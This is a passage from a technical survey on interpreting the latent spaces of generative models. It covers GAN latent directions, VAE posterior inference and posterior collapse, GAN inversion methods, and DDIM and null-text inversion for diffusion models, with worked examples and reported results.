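A meaningful change can also be too small to rank highly. On Progressive GAN, SeFa failed to find a direction for eyeglasses. The closest direction had the same scores as its gender direction, raising the score for "male" by 0.55 and the score for glasses by only 0.09. Shen and Zhou explain that glasses are not a large variation, so SeFa's objective does not favour them. Someone who looked only at the leading SeFa directions might conclude that the generator has no separate representation of glasses,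 although InterFaceGAN had found a direction that worked better.

### Directions that another network can tell apart

Voynov and Babenko look for directions whose effects are easy to distinguish, without requiring a large change. They keep the generator fixed and train a matrix, whose columns are the directions, together with a second network, the *reconstructor*. For each training example, they sample a random code z, move it a random distance along a random column, and generate images from the codes before and after the move. The reconstructor takes both images and predicts the direction and distance of the move.

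If two directions both changed a digit's thickness and slant, the reconstructor would often confuse them, so training makes them more distinct. Training could also make the steps so long that nearly every code moved in a given direction gives the same image. The direction would then be trivial to recognise but useless, so Voynov and Babenko fix the length of the columns. Having the reconstructor predict the distance also helps, because without this part of the task some directions still turned every image into the same one.

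Being easy to distinguish does not make a direction interpretable, much as recoverable variables in InfoGAN did not have to control one property each. "Turn right and smile" and "turn right and frown" are easy to tell apart, but each changes two things. Voynov and Babenko tested interpretability separately by asking eleven people with experience in machine learning whether each direction had a consistent effect and changed only one easily understood factor. The table gives the reconstructor's accuracy, followed in brackets by the share of positive judgements:

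| Images | Learned directions | Random directions | Coordinate axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.88 (0.47) | 0.46 (0.06) | 0.48 (0.00) |
| Anime faces | 0.99 (0.26) | 0.85 (0.00) | 0.89 (0.00) |
| Celebrity faces | 0.90 (0.30) | 0.60 (0.29) | 0.82 (0.22) |
| BigGAN | 0.85 (0.69) | 0.76 (0.19) | 0.66 (0.66) |

The method clearly helped on digits and anime faces. On celebrity faces, it raised the reconstructor's accuracy from 0.60 to 0.90, but people found the learned directions no more interpretable than random ones. On BigGAN, its directions were barely better than the coordinate axes. But it found some directions that few people would have thought to look for, including one that turns the background white and leaves the object intact. *LatentCLR* (Yüksel, Simsar and colleagues, 2021) found a similar direction with a different unsupervised method and showed that it transfers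 from one BigGAN class to others.

The method only needs a way to turn codes into images, so it also works with VAEs. Schön, Selvan and Petersen (2022), in *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods*, applied it to a GAN and a VAE trained on 246,016 slices from chest CT scans of 1,010 patients. Both models had 32 latent coordinates. The same eight directions appeared in both: width, height, size, rotation, vertical position in the image, thickness, breast size and position along the body. Because the models learned from separate two-dimensional slices, Schön and colleagues take the direction for position along the body as evidence that the models capture three-dimensional structure. But this direction might only reflect that neighbouring slices look alike, which would be enough to place them near one another in latent space.

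The reconstructor was more accurate on the VAE than on the GAN in every configuration. Schön and colleagues suggest that VAE latent spaces may be inherently easier to interpret, but changes may just be easier to recognise in the VAE's simpler images. Those images were much less realistic, with a Fréchet Inception Distance of 93.9 against 33.4 for the GAN (lower is better). The first author, who has no formal training in reading medical images, named the directions. Such training is probably not needed to label "rotation" or "width", but the study does not show that the method can find directions of clinical interest.

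### Editing one channel at a time

Changing one coordinate of w affects the style parameters of whole layers, so it usually alters several attributes. Wu and colleagues instead change one style parameter at a time. To find useful ones, they calculate which pixels each parameter affects most and compare those pixels with a map of regions such as hair, mouth and ears. They count a parameter as local if it mostly affects the same region across 1,000 images.

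For faces, 1,871 of the 6,048 parameters that act on the generator's internal channels were local. None of the other 3,040 style parameters, which control the conversion to colours, was local. The edits can be very fine, with separate parameters controlling whether an ear is visible, what shape it is and whether it has an earring. But a local change is not always meaningful. Of the ten most local parameters for each region, Wu and colleagues judged that between four and ten controlled a meaningful attribute.

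They can also search for a chosen attribute with 10 to 30 example images, far fewer than InterFaceGAN uses. For grey hair, they measure how many standard deviations each parameter in the examples lies from its average over all generated faces. They then divide the mean of these differences by their spread. A parameter that averages 2 standard deviations above the overall mean, with a spread of 0.5 among the examples, gets a relevance of 4. If the examples also share something else, such as wrinkles, a parameter for wrinkles could score just as highly.

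In ordinary use, the 512 numbers in w determine all 9,088 style parameters, so changing just one parameter usually gives the generator a combination that no single w would produce.

### Curved paths

Every method so far uses the same direction at every code, but the effect can depend on where one starts. Härkönen and colleagues found a direction that added wrinkles to adult faces but had no significant effect on a child's. Tzelepis, Tzimiropoulos and Patras (2022), in *WarpedGANSpace*, let the direction itself change from place to place. For each path they learn a function

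f(z) = Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−γᵢ‖z − sᵢ‖²)

Each term of f is a smooth hill or hollow centred on sᵢ, with height αᵢ and a width that depends on γᵢ. To follow the path, one repeatedly calculates the slope of f at the current code and takes a small step uphill. Tzelepis and colleagues arrange the terms in pairs, a hill and a hollow of equal width. If these are very wide, the slope points in almost the same direction everywhere and the path is straight, so Voynov and Babenko's method is a special case. Both methods are trained the same way, with a reconstructor that predicts which path the code followed and how far it went.

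To compare the methods, they picked each method's best path for five attributes of faces and followed all the paths for the same latent distance. Pretrained networks measured how much each attribute changed:

| Attribute | WarpedGANSpace | Voynov and Babenko | GANSpace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning the head sideways | 43.7° | 18.9° | 17.7° |
| Tilting the head up or down | 22.5° | 8.3° | 7.5° |
| Smile score | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
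| Race score (skin colour) | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Hair score | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

The curved paths turned the head more than twice as far while changing skin colour less than either kind of straight path. However, they did not isolate the turn especially well. For each path, Tzelepis and colleagues measured how strongly each effect correlated with progress along it. On the curved path for turning the head, the turn accounted for 32% of the total correlation, compared with 24% for Voynov and Babenko and 27% for GANSpace. A change in identity, as measured by a face recognition network, accounted for 52% on the curved path. Some of this apparent change may come from the turn itself, since the network may give a lower similarity score to the same face at a different angle.

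Choi and colleagues studied the shape of W more directly with *Local Basis*, a method that calculates a separate set of directions at each code. They found that W is warped, so a global direction that works in one region can fail in another. This fits the earlier finding in *Rayleigh EigenDirections (REDs)* that recomputed paths preserve identity better than straight ones. But for attributes that a single number can describe, such as smiling, REDs performed only about as well as global directions and sometimes failed. The curvature of W may therefore matter most for properties like identity, which the REDs study represents with 512 numbers.

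## Inferring the code behind an observed output in VAEs and GANs

The directions in the previous section start from codes that the generator sampled. To apply them to a photograph, one first needs the photograph's code. A VAE has an encoder that estimates this code, while a GAN requires searching for it or training an encoder afterwards. In both cases, the estimated code can reproduce the image and still be misleading, which is easiest to see in a model small enough to solve by hand.

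### A posterior worked by hand

Suppose the prior for a single code z is N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The decoder outputs 2z plus noise with a variance of 1, and we observe x = 3. The code 1.5 would decode to exactly 3. But codes closer to zero are more common, and the noise could have supplied the difference. Bayes' rule weighs these two considerations:

log p(z|x) = −½z² − ½(3 − 2z)² + constant = −½ · 5(z − 1.2)² + constant

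The −½z² term comes from the prior and the other squared term from the decoder. Together they give a normal distribution with mean 1.2 and variance 1/5 = 0.2. Even with perfect inference, the mean code decodes to 2.4 instead of the observed output, because the prior pulls the mean towards zero.

The strength of the pull depends on the noise. With a noise variance of 4, the posterior mean would be only 0.75, which decodes to 1.5. With a variance of 0.01, the posterior mean would be almost exactly 1.5 and the pull would nearly disappear. A VAE of faces may therefore reconstruct an unusually wide smile as slightly narrower, even if the encoder makes no mistake.

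The inferred code is a distribution with mean 1.2 and standard deviation 0.45. About 95% of the probability lies between 0.32 and 2.08, so reporting only 1.2 overstates the certainty. Sometimes the mean isn't a plausible code at all. If the decoder computed z² instead of 2z, an output of 4 could come equally well from a code near 2 or near −2, but their average is 0, which decodes to 0 instead of 4.

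### The evidence lower bound

A VAE's encoder only approximates the posterior, usually with a normal distribution q(z|x) whose coordinates are independent. Whatever q is, we can write

log p(x) = E[log (p(x|z) p(z) / q(z|x))] + E[log (q(z|x) / p(z|x))]

where E averages over codes drawn from q. The two fractions multiply to p(x|z) p(z) / p(z|x), which equals p(x) by Bayes' rule. The second average is KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)), the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true posterior. Since a KL divergence is never negative, the first average can never exceed log p(x). This is the *evidence lower bound* (ELBO), and rearranging it gives the VAE objective from earlier:

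ELBO = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

In the example, the outputs have a variance of 2² + 1 = 5, so log p(3) is −2.62. Here are three possible answers from an encoder, in nats:

| Encoder's distribution | Reconstruction term | Divergence from prior | ELBO | Gap to log p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(1.2, 0.2), the true posterior | −1.50 | 1.12 | −2.62 | 0 |
| N(1.5, 0.2) | −1.32 | 1.53 | −2.85 | 0.23 |
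| N(0, 1), the prior | −7.42 | 0 | −7.42 | 4.80 |

Centring the distribution on 1.5 improves the reconstruction by 0.18 nats but adds 0.41 nats to the divergence from the prior. If the decoder is fixed, log p(x) is fixed too, so any change to the encoder that raises the ELBO must bring q closer to the true posterior. During ordinary training the decoder changes too, so a higher ELBO can come from a better model, a better encoder, or a decoder whose posteriors are easier to approximate.

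### Where the encoder's error comes from

The gap has two sources. One is the limited form of q. In the z² example, a single normal distribution can cover only one of the two likely codes. Even if it covers that one perfectly, the gap is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and longer training would not reduce it. The earlier rotated rectangle model had a milder version of the same problem.

The other source is *amortised inference*, which uses one encoder network for every output instead of solving each inference problem separately. This makes inference fast, but the network may not return the best available distribution for each output. Suppose it returns N(1.0, 0.2) for x = 3. A normal distribution could have matched the posterior exactly, so the whole gap of 0.1 nats is an *amortisation gap*.

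To separate amortisation error from error due to the form of q in a real VAE, one can freeze the decoder and adjust the mean and variance of q for a single output by gradient ascent on the ELBO, starting from the encoder's values. The increase in the ELBO estimates the amortisation gap. Any remaining gap comes from the form of q, unless the search failed to find the best values, but measuring it requires a separate estimate of log p(x). When explaining one photograph, the extra search takes little compute and is worth doing, because amortisation error comes from the encoder and doesn't reflect how the decoder makes images.

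### Posterior collapse

Sometimes the encoder returns a distribution close to the prior for every output. This is called *posterior collapse*, and it can affect the whole code or only some coordinates. It can be the best solution, as in the small model, although people often think of it as a training failure.

Suppose the outputs have variance 5, the decoder's noise variance is fixed at σ², and training must find the weight w in wz. The model's outputs have variance w² + σ², so the best fit is w² = 5 − σ². This gives the weight of 2 used above when σ² = 1, and a weight of 1 when σ² = 4. Once σ² reaches 5, the noise accounts for all the variation, the best weight is zero, and x carries no information about z. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, derive a general criterion of this kind, under which collapse occurs when the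 decoder's variance exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data covariance matrix, which is the variance along the direction in which the data vary most. They report that experiments with various VAE architectures agreed well with it.

β-VAE multiplies the divergence by β, which has the same effect on the best weight as multiplying the noise variance by β. By the same arithmetic, any β of 5 or more would collapse this model when σ² = 1.

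A very flexible decoder can also cause collapse. If the small decoder could choose its own noise variance, it could ignore z and output N(0, 5). This gives the same overall distribution of outputs as N(2z, 1), so using the code does not improve the fit to the data. If the encoder is imperfect, training favors a decoder that ignores z, because the posterior for such a decoder is the prior, which the encoder can easily match. Text decoders that predict each word from the previous ones are prone to collapse because they can produce fluent sentences without a code.

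*λ-VAE* (2026) lists the usual remedies for posterior collapse, such as reweighting the divergence or allowing q to take more complicated shapes, but argues that they are global fixes that don't explain why collapse occurs. In *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs*, Song, Kim and Lee (2025) consider collapse at individual data points. Methods that guarantee identifiable codes can prevent it but restrict the network's architecture, so Song, Kim and Lee add a loss based on the properties of injective functions. They tested it on five image datasets, including ones of digits and faces.

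Collapse can make an explanation misleading because the encoder still returns a value for every coordinate. If a coordinate is near 0 for some face, a reader who believes it controls smiling will conclude that the smile is average, even though the coordinate may be near 0 for every face. The code also looks typical of the prior, and the reconstruction looks fine if the other coordinates carry enough information. A coordinate has collapsed if its divergence from the prior, averaged over many outputs, is close to zero.

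When a VAE's encoder returns the prior for a latent coordinate whatever the input, either the encoder or the decoder could be responsible. To find out which, one has to vary the coordinate, starting from many base codes, and check the decoder's output. If the output changes, the decoder uses the coordinate, and a better inference method could recover it. If the output never changes, the decoder ignores the coordinate, so its true posterior is the prior and no encoder could do better.

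### Inverting a GAN

Inversion for a GAN usually means finding one code instead of a distribution. The direct method is to optimise the code. Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019), in *Image2StyleGAN*, start from an initial code w, generate an image, compare it with the target x, and move w in the direction that reduces

L(w) = L_percept(G(w), x) + (λ/N) ‖G(w) − x‖²

Abdal and colleagues adjust the code until the loss stops falling, while keeping the generator G fixed. The first term of the loss, L_percept, measures differences between the generated image and the observed one in the features of a pretrained image classifier. The second term is the average squared error over the image's N values. They needed both terms because pixel error alone did not find a high-quality code.

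The loss contains no prior, so inversion by optimisation will favour any code that improves the match, however unlikely that code is under the prior. In the hand-worked model, minimising squared error alone would give z = 1.5 instead of 1.2. For an output of 9, it would give z = 4.5, which the prior almost never produces.

The alternative is to train an encoder for the finished generator. A simple way is to sample codes, generate images from them, and train the encoder to recover the codes. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *In-Domain GAN Inversion for Faithful Reconstruction and Editability*, point out that such an encoder is never trained on real photographs. They train theirs on photographs, pass its codes through the fixed generator, and penalise differences between the reconstruction and the original. They also use a discriminator to make the reconstructions look more realistic.

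Zhu and colleagues then combine the two methods. The encoder E gives the starting code, and optimisation refines it by minimising

‖x − G(z)‖ + λ₁‖F(x) − F(G(z))‖ + λ₂‖z − E(G(z))‖

where F extracts the classifier features. The last term keeps z near the code that the encoder would return for the generated image. If the search wanders to a strange code that happens to produce a good picture, the encoder will tend to return a more ordinary one and the penalty will be large. Inverting an image this way took 8 seconds, against 290 for Image2StyleGAN on the same type of graphics card. *Image Inversion* (2025), a survey, still sorts GAN inversion methods into these three groups.

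### Accurate codes that edit badly

In StyleGAN, the search can run in different latent spaces. In W it adjusts 512 numbers, while in W+ it adjusts 9,216, because W+ has a separate code for each layer. Abdal and colleagues could not get reasonable reconstructions in W but got very good ones in W+.

Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021), in *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation*, note that a code in W+ can be abnormal in two ways. The layers may receive different codes, although in training they all received the same one, and each code may be one that the mapping network would never produce. Their encoder, *e4e*, is designed to discourage both. It outputs a single code plus an offset for each further layer. Its training penalizes large offsets and uses a discriminator that learns to tell the encoder's codes from genuine samples of W.

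One test compared e4e with the same encoder without these restrictions. It used 5,000 faces generated from sampled codes, so the correct codes were known. e4e's codes were on average 57.7 from the originals, compared with 364.5 for the unrestricted encoder. This distance is more informative than any reconstruction score for judging which code lies behind an image.

On photographs, the restricted encoder reproduced faces and horses less accurately. In a study with 87 respondents, people saw pairs of images, one from each encoder, and chose the more realistic one:

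| Images | Squared error, unrestricted | Squared error, e4e | Preferred e4e's reconstruction | Preferred e4e's edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.03 | 0.05 | 56.3% | 85.7% |
| Cars | 0.10 | 0.10 | 74.3% | 81.7% |
| Horses | 0.11 | 0.16 | 93.5% | 86.5% |

Codes further from W match the photograph better but respond worse to editing, which is called the *distortion–editability tradeoff*. For cars, the restrictions cause no loss of accuracy when results are reported to two decimal places, so the tradeoff is not equally strong in every case. The respondents judged only realism, so an edit that barely changed the photograph could have done well.

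In *Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images*, Roich, Mokady and colleagues (2021) found that the same step along a pose direction turned faces by 15 degrees when the code was in W, but by only 11.2 degrees when it was in W+. The W+ codes reproduced the faces more accurately, with a squared error of 0.043 against 0.08 for W. With e4e, most of the accuracy and nearly all of the effect remained, as the error was 0.05 and the head turned 14.6 degrees.

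Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern with their penalised search. The table gives the squared error of the reconstructions and, for edited images, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where lower is better:

| Images | Error, Image2StyleGAN | Error, in-domain | FID after editing, Image2StyleGAN | FID after editing, in-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.026 | 0.053 | 31.6 | 17.4 |
| Towers | 0.061 | 0.087 | 76.4 | 19.9 |
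| Bedrooms | 0.036 | 0.066 | 67.1 | 15.4 |

Increasing the weight of the penalty worsened reconstruction but improved the edited images, which supports the idea that the penalty causes the difference.

FID is weaker evidence than it looks, though. It compares the mean and covariance of classifier features between two sets of images. *A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Editing* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2022) explains that FID assumes those features follow a normal distribution, and that the sliced Wasserstein distance (SWD) is an alternative without that assumption. For edited faces in the e4e experiment, the unrestricted encoder had the better FID (62.5 against 81.1), but e4e had the better SWD (43.6 against 48.8), and respondents strongly preferred e4e. The two scores agree in Zhu and colleagues' comparison, where in-domain inversion also had the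 better SWD for all three kinds of edited image.

Lopez, Hinojosa and colleagues (2025) write in *MambaStyle* that existing methods still struggle to balance reconstruction, editability and computational efficiency. They present a smaller, faster encoder that they say balances the three better.

### Tuning the generator to one image

Roich and colleagues avoid the tradeoff by changing the generator. Their method, *pivotal tuning*, first finds the best code in W for the photograph. This code, called the pivot, gives a similar face but often not quite the same person. The method then freezes the pivot and trains the generator's weights until the pivot produces the photograph. The squared error fell to 0.014, and the pose edit still turned the head by 14.9 degrees. Identity similarity, measured with a face recognition network, was 0.90, compared with 0.80 for W and 0.85 for W+.

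This is a very good result for editing a photograph, but it doesn't help explain the original generator because the improvement comes from a different one. In the hand-worked model, the code 1.2 decodes to 2.4. Changing the decoder's weight from 2 to 2.5 makes it decode to exactly 3, but a unit step in z now adds 2.5 to every output instead of 2. The perfect reconstruction doesn't make 1.2 a more accurate code for the output under the original decoder.

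Roich and colleagues found that tuning StyleGAN also damaged the images generated from distant codes, especially when they tuned one generator to several people. To limit this, they added a penalty. At each tuning step, they sample a random code, move a fixed distance from the pivot towards it, and penalise any difference between the images that the original and tuned generators produce at that point. With this penalty, a generator tuned to 12 people produced almost the same images from random codes as it had before tuning.

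Sevriugov and Oseledets (2023), in *Robust GAN inversion*, found that tuning the generator's weights with only a weak penalty on changes reduced image quality and removed much of the generator's ability to vary attributes. Their method learns a separate penalty for each weight and reached a squared error of 0.007 on faces, against 0.024 for pivotal tuning in the same comparison. But it first retrains part of StyleGAN2 to learn the penalties, so the resulting generator differs even more from the model one may have wanted to explain.

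A tuned generator can still suggest hypotheses about the original, for example that a pose direction works near this pivot. Applying the direction to the pivot in the original generator tests this. The explanation should also include the difference between the photograph and the original generator's image at the pivot, since the original may be unable to generate what is missing.

### What a GAN leaves out

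A reconstruction may be poor because the generator cannot produce the image or because the search failed to find the right code. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to distinguish the two causes.

The first step was to look for kinds of object that the generator draws too rarely. A segmentation network labelled every pixel in 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images with one of 336 classes. A Progressive GAN trained on churches produced too few pixels of people, cars and fences. The overall mismatch was measured with a single score, which works like FID but uses the pixel counts. On bedrooms, the score was 428.4 for the older WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. Two samples of real bedrooms differed by 5.6, so even StyleGAN's mismatch was larger than sampling error.

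Bau and colleagues needed inversion to see what happens to the person in a particular photograph, which these statistics cannot show. But ordinary inversion of the 15-layer Progressive GAN failed even on images the GAN had generated, so a person missing from a reconstruction would not have shown that the GAN was unable to generate that person.

They therefore split the generator after its first few layers and searched for the activations r that enter the later layers, G_f, instead of the code z. Every image the whole generator can make is an output of G_f, so if G_f cannot make an image, the whole generator cannot either. Searching for r is also much easier, and on generated images it recovered activations and pixels with an accuracy above 99%.

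Applied to photographs, the method reproduced buildings and rooms but skipped large human figures. The generator drew the scene as if nobody had been there, rather than drawing distorted people. A generator trained on bedrooms turned a dining table with a white cloth into something resembling a bed with a white sheet.

This is good evidence of omission, but not proof. The search's high accuracy is for generated images, and it may be less reliable on photographs. The search also penalised activations far from those the early layers would produce, so some omissions may reflect the penalty rather than a strict limit of G_f. Even if G_f can reproduce a fence, the whole generator may not be able to, because the early layers may be unable to produce the required activations.

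### When a good reconstruction is evidence about the model

Abdal and colleagues inverted 25 images with a StyleGAN trained only on human faces. The reconstructions included recognisable cats, dogs, paintings and cars, besides faces. This is not evidence that the generator had learned about cars, and the codes offer a clue to how it reproduced them. Their average distance from the code of the average face was 31 for faces, 71 for cats, 83 for cars and 104 for paintings. Interpolation worked well between two faces but failed between images of different classes, where outlines of human faces appeared in the intermediate images. Abdal and colleagues suspect that the early layers still produced a face and the later layers painted over it.

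Zhu and colleagues used a face generator to invert an image of a bedroom. Image2StyleGAN's unrestricted search reproduced the bedroom, while their own method left the outline of a face visible. Their reconstruction is less accurate, but it is better evidence of what the generator has learned. A method that can reproduce a bedroom with a face model would also reproduce almost any face, so its success on a particular face reveals little about this.

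A close reconstruction shows less about the generator when the search can adjust more values. StyleGAN adds a map of random noise at each layer, and Zhu and colleagues tried replacing these maps with features from the encoder. The squared error was 0.068 when they replaced only the maps in the first block of layers and 0.00038 when they replaced them all. But the encoder was then supplying 181,920 numbers to reproduce an image of 196,608, so it could pass nearly the whole picture through the generator. Interpolation also got worse, with FID rising from 41.9 to 58.3. If 512 numbers are enough to reproduce a photograph that wasn't in the training data, most of the detail must have come from the generator's weights.

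Even then, the reconstruction shows only that the generator can make something like the photograph. Explaining the photograph by its code also requires knowing whether another code would reproduce it equally well. For the same face images, Abdal and colleagues' search ended at an average distance of 31 from the average face when it started there and 36 when it started from random codes. The random starts also gave a higher loss, so some of these searches may have stopped at poor solutions. Comparing the codes found from several starting points would reveal such differences for a particular photograph.

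The code should also agree with what the generator's latent directions mean. Zhu and colleagues tested this with planes from InterFaceGAN, which separate, for example, the codes of faces with glasses from those of faces without. They inverted photographs and checked whether each code fell on the side of the plane that matched a classifier's label for the photograph. For age, gender, glasses and pose, codes from in-domain inversion matched the labels more reliably than codes from Image2StyleGAN, although Image2StyleGAN reproduced the pixels more accurately.

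## Recovering the starting noise in diffusion and flow models

Inverting a GAN requires a search or a trained encoder. Diffusion and flow models appear to need neither, because one can run the generation process backwards, from the image to the noise. The standard diffusion sampler doesn't allow this, since it adds fresh noise at every step, which one can't recover from the finished image. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) showed that one can leave out the fresh noise without retraining the network. The resulting sampler, DDIM, produces exactly one image from each starting noise.

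### Reversing one step

Write x₀ for the image and x_T for the starting noise. At stage t, the array is a mixture of the image and noise ε:

x_t = √a_t x₀ + √(1 − a_t) ε

a_t is 1 for the clean image and almost 0 for the starting noise. The network receives x_t and returns an estimate of the noise, e_t(x_t). A DDIM step uses this estimate to predict the clean image, then adds the same estimate back at a lower strength:

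x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) e_t(x_t)) / √a_t

x_{t−1} = √a_{t−1} x̂₀ + √(1 − a_{t−1}) e_t(x_t)

Solving for x_t gives the reverse step:

x_t = √(a_t/a_{t−1}) x_{t−1} + [√(1 − a_t) − √(a_t(1 − a_{t−1})/a_{t−1})] e_t(x_t)

This equation is circular, because calculating x_t requires the network's estimate at x_t. *DDIM inversion* therefore uses the estimate at the previous point, e_t(x_{t−1}), and assumes that the two estimates are nearly equal.

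A model with a single pixel shows the resulting error. Suppose the pixel's value has a standard normal distribution over the training images, and one step leads from a_t = 0.5 to the clean image. The best noise estimate is then 0.71x_t, and the sampler turns 1.41 into 1.00. Reversing this step exactly requires the noise estimate at 1.41, which is 1.00. DDIM inversion instead uses the estimate at 1.00, which is 0.71, and returns 1.21 rather than 1.41. Sampling from 1.21 gives 0.85, so the reconstruction is 15% too low. Splitting the step in two, with a = 0.85 in between, improves the reconstruction to 0.97.

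Large models also reconstruct images more accurately with more steps. Song and colleagues' reconstruction error fell from 0.014 with 10 steps to 0.0001 with 1,000. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) reports reasonable reconstructions of real photographs with as few as 250 reverse steps.

### Why strong prompts make it worse

Models that follow text prompts usually rely on *classifier-free guidance*. The network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt C and once with an empty prompt ∅, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

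guided estimate = w e(x, C) + (1 − w) e(x, ∅)

Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, uses w = 7.5 by default. If the two estimates for some pixel are 0.30 and 0.20, the guided estimate is 7.5 × 0.30 − 6.5 × 0.20 = 0.95. Guidance can also amplify errors. If the two estimates have independent errors of the same size, the guided estimate's error is about ten times as large.

Mokady, Hertz and colleagues (2023), in *Null-text Inversion for Editing Real Images using Guided Diffusion Models*, found that guided inversion produces visible artefacts and may return noise that no longer follows a normal distribution. Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja (2024), in *There and Back Again*, found that as the guidance scale w rose from 1 to 5 in Stable Diffusion XL, the reconstruction error rose from 0.10 to 0.58 on LPIPS, a measure of image difference based on a trained network's features.

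### Traces of the image in the noise

Even without guidance, the recovered noise differs from real noise. Staniszewski and colleagues generated images from known noise with seven models, inverted the images with 100 steps, and compared the recovered noise with the original.

In real starting noise, every value is independent of its neighbours. To test this for the recovered noise, they divided the arrays into 8 × 8 patches, calculated the correlation between every pair of positions in a patch, and averaged the 20 strongest. Real noise scores about 0.039 instead of zero, because among thousands of pairs some are always correlated by chance. They also measured the average error separately for smooth areas of the image, such as sky or a plain wall, where neighbouring pixels barely differ:

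| Model | Runs on | Correlation in recovered noise | Error, smooth areas | Error, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADM, 32 × 32 | Pixels | 0.382 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| ADM, 64 × 64 | Pixels | 0.126 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| ADM, 256 × 256 | Pixels | 0.161 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Pixels | 0.498 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Latent diffusion model (faces) | Compressed array | 0.045 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| DiT | Compressed array | 0.103 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
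| SDXL | Compressed array | 0.155 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

In DeepFloyd IF, the correlations are strong enough that the rough shape of the original object is visible in the recovered noise. The noise recovered from the latent diffusion model is barely distinguishable from real noise on this measure. Staniszewski and colleagues attribute this to the model's training data, which consists of centred faces, usually on uniform backgrounds.

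The error is larger in smooth areas for all seven models. The recovered noise also varies too little there. Real noise has a standard deviation of 1, while the standard deviation of DeepFloyd IF's recovered noise is 0.46 in smooth areas and 0.72 elsewhere. For the face model, a standard deviation of 0.59 outside smooth areas is hard to reconcile with an average error of only 0.03.

To find where the error arises, Staniszewski and colleagues began every inversion step from the correct array, saved during sampling, so that earlier errors could not carry over. In a test with 4,000 images and 50 steps, the first five inversion steps in DiT produced 60% of the total error in smooth areas and 45% elsewhere. In the 64 × 64 ADM model, the shares were 61% and 55%. The network's estimates in these steps were also much too uniform in smooth areas. The single-pixel example suggests that the network estimates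 too little noise because, at each inversion step, it receives an array that is cleaner than it should be at that stage. A clear sky also has no texture that the network could mistake for noise.

Using more steps helps but does not solve the problem. In DeepFloyd IF, the correlation fell from 0.783 with 10 steps to 0.249 with 1,000, which is still six times the correlation in real noise.

### Effects on interpolation and editing

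Staniszewski and colleagues generated 20,000 images, inverted them to recover the starting noise, and interpolated between random pairs of noises with spherical linear interpolation (slerp). Image quality stayed steady along the whole path between original noises, but both quality and variety declined towards the middle of the path between recovered noises. Slerp corrects the length of a noise vector but not correlations between neighbouring values.

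To test editing, they inverted images under one prompt and generated new ones from the recovered noise under another. As a control, they used the new prompt with the original noise. In DeepFloyd IF, images generated from the recovered noise were less similar to the new prompt than the controls were (0.614 versus 0.649) and more similar to the old prompt (0.353 versus 0.273). Smooth backgrounds were particularly hard to change.

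The study also treats these edits' closer resemblance to the source image as a fault, but someone who wants to change a dog's collar would probably want that resemblance. The weaker match to the new prompt, however, is a real drawback.

The proposed fix is to replace the first few inversion steps by mixing the image with fresh random noise, as in training, and to start DDIM inversion from the resulting noisy image. Replacing the first two of 50 steps lowered the correlation in DeepFloyd IF from 0.64 to 0.05 and left the reconstruction error unchanged at 0.07. In SDXL, similarity to the new prompt rose from 0.695 to 0.722, compared with 0.733 for the original noise. Interpolation also improved.

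The fix can reduce accuracy. SDXL's LPIPS error rose from 0.100 to 0.137 without guidance, although it fell with w = 2 or more. DiT's reconstruction error rose from 0.05 to 0.07 in the main results and to 0.085 in the appendix. This increase is considerable, though the paper describes the fix as having no major effect on reconstruction.

The fix has a further drawback for explanation. It makes the recovered noise look like a typical sample, but not necessarily closer to the noise that produced the image. Part of the recovered noise is now random, so two runs on the same photograph return different codes. Staniszewski and colleagues use this variation to produce several edits of one picture, but anyone who wants a single code for a photograph has to choose one arbitrarily.

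### Null-text inversion

Mokady and colleagues address the error from guidance. They leave the recovered noise alone and correct the sampling that follows:

1. Run DDIM inversion with w = 1 and save every intermediate array.
2. Start sampling from the recovered noise with w = 7.5, and measure how far the first step lands from the saved array for that stage.
3. Adjust the *null-text embedding*, the list of numbers that represents the empty prompt, until the distance is small.
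4. Continue from the array just reached, and adjust a new embedding for the next step, starting from the previous one.

In the earlier example, inversion with w = 1 used the estimate 0.30, but guided sampling uses 0.95, so it leaves the saved path. If adjusting the embedding raises the empty-prompt estimate from 0.20 to 0.30, the guided estimate becomes 7.5 × 0.30 − 6.5 × 0.30 = 0.30, and sampling returns to the path. The prompt stays the same, so the user can still edit the picture by changing the prompt's words. Mokady and colleagues also tried a single adjusted embedding for all steps, but the reconstructions were clearly worse.

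If the two estimates have to agree, one can use the prompt's own embedding in place of the empty one. *Negative-prompt Inversion* (2023) does this and skips the optimisation. It is an approximation, because its derivation assumes that sampling is still close to the saved path at each step. *Stylistic Attribute Control in Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) still uses optimisation, adapted to a model with numerical style settings. It adjusts the embedding for a setting of zero instead of the one for the empty prompt. Adjusting both embeddings together gave worse results.

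Unlike pivotal tuning of a GAN, null-text inversion leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the reconstruction still comes from the original network. But the photograph's details are now divided between the starting noise and a separate embedding for each step, so the noise alone no longer determines the reconstruction. None of the embeddings corresponds to words a person could read.

### Iterating towards an exact inverse

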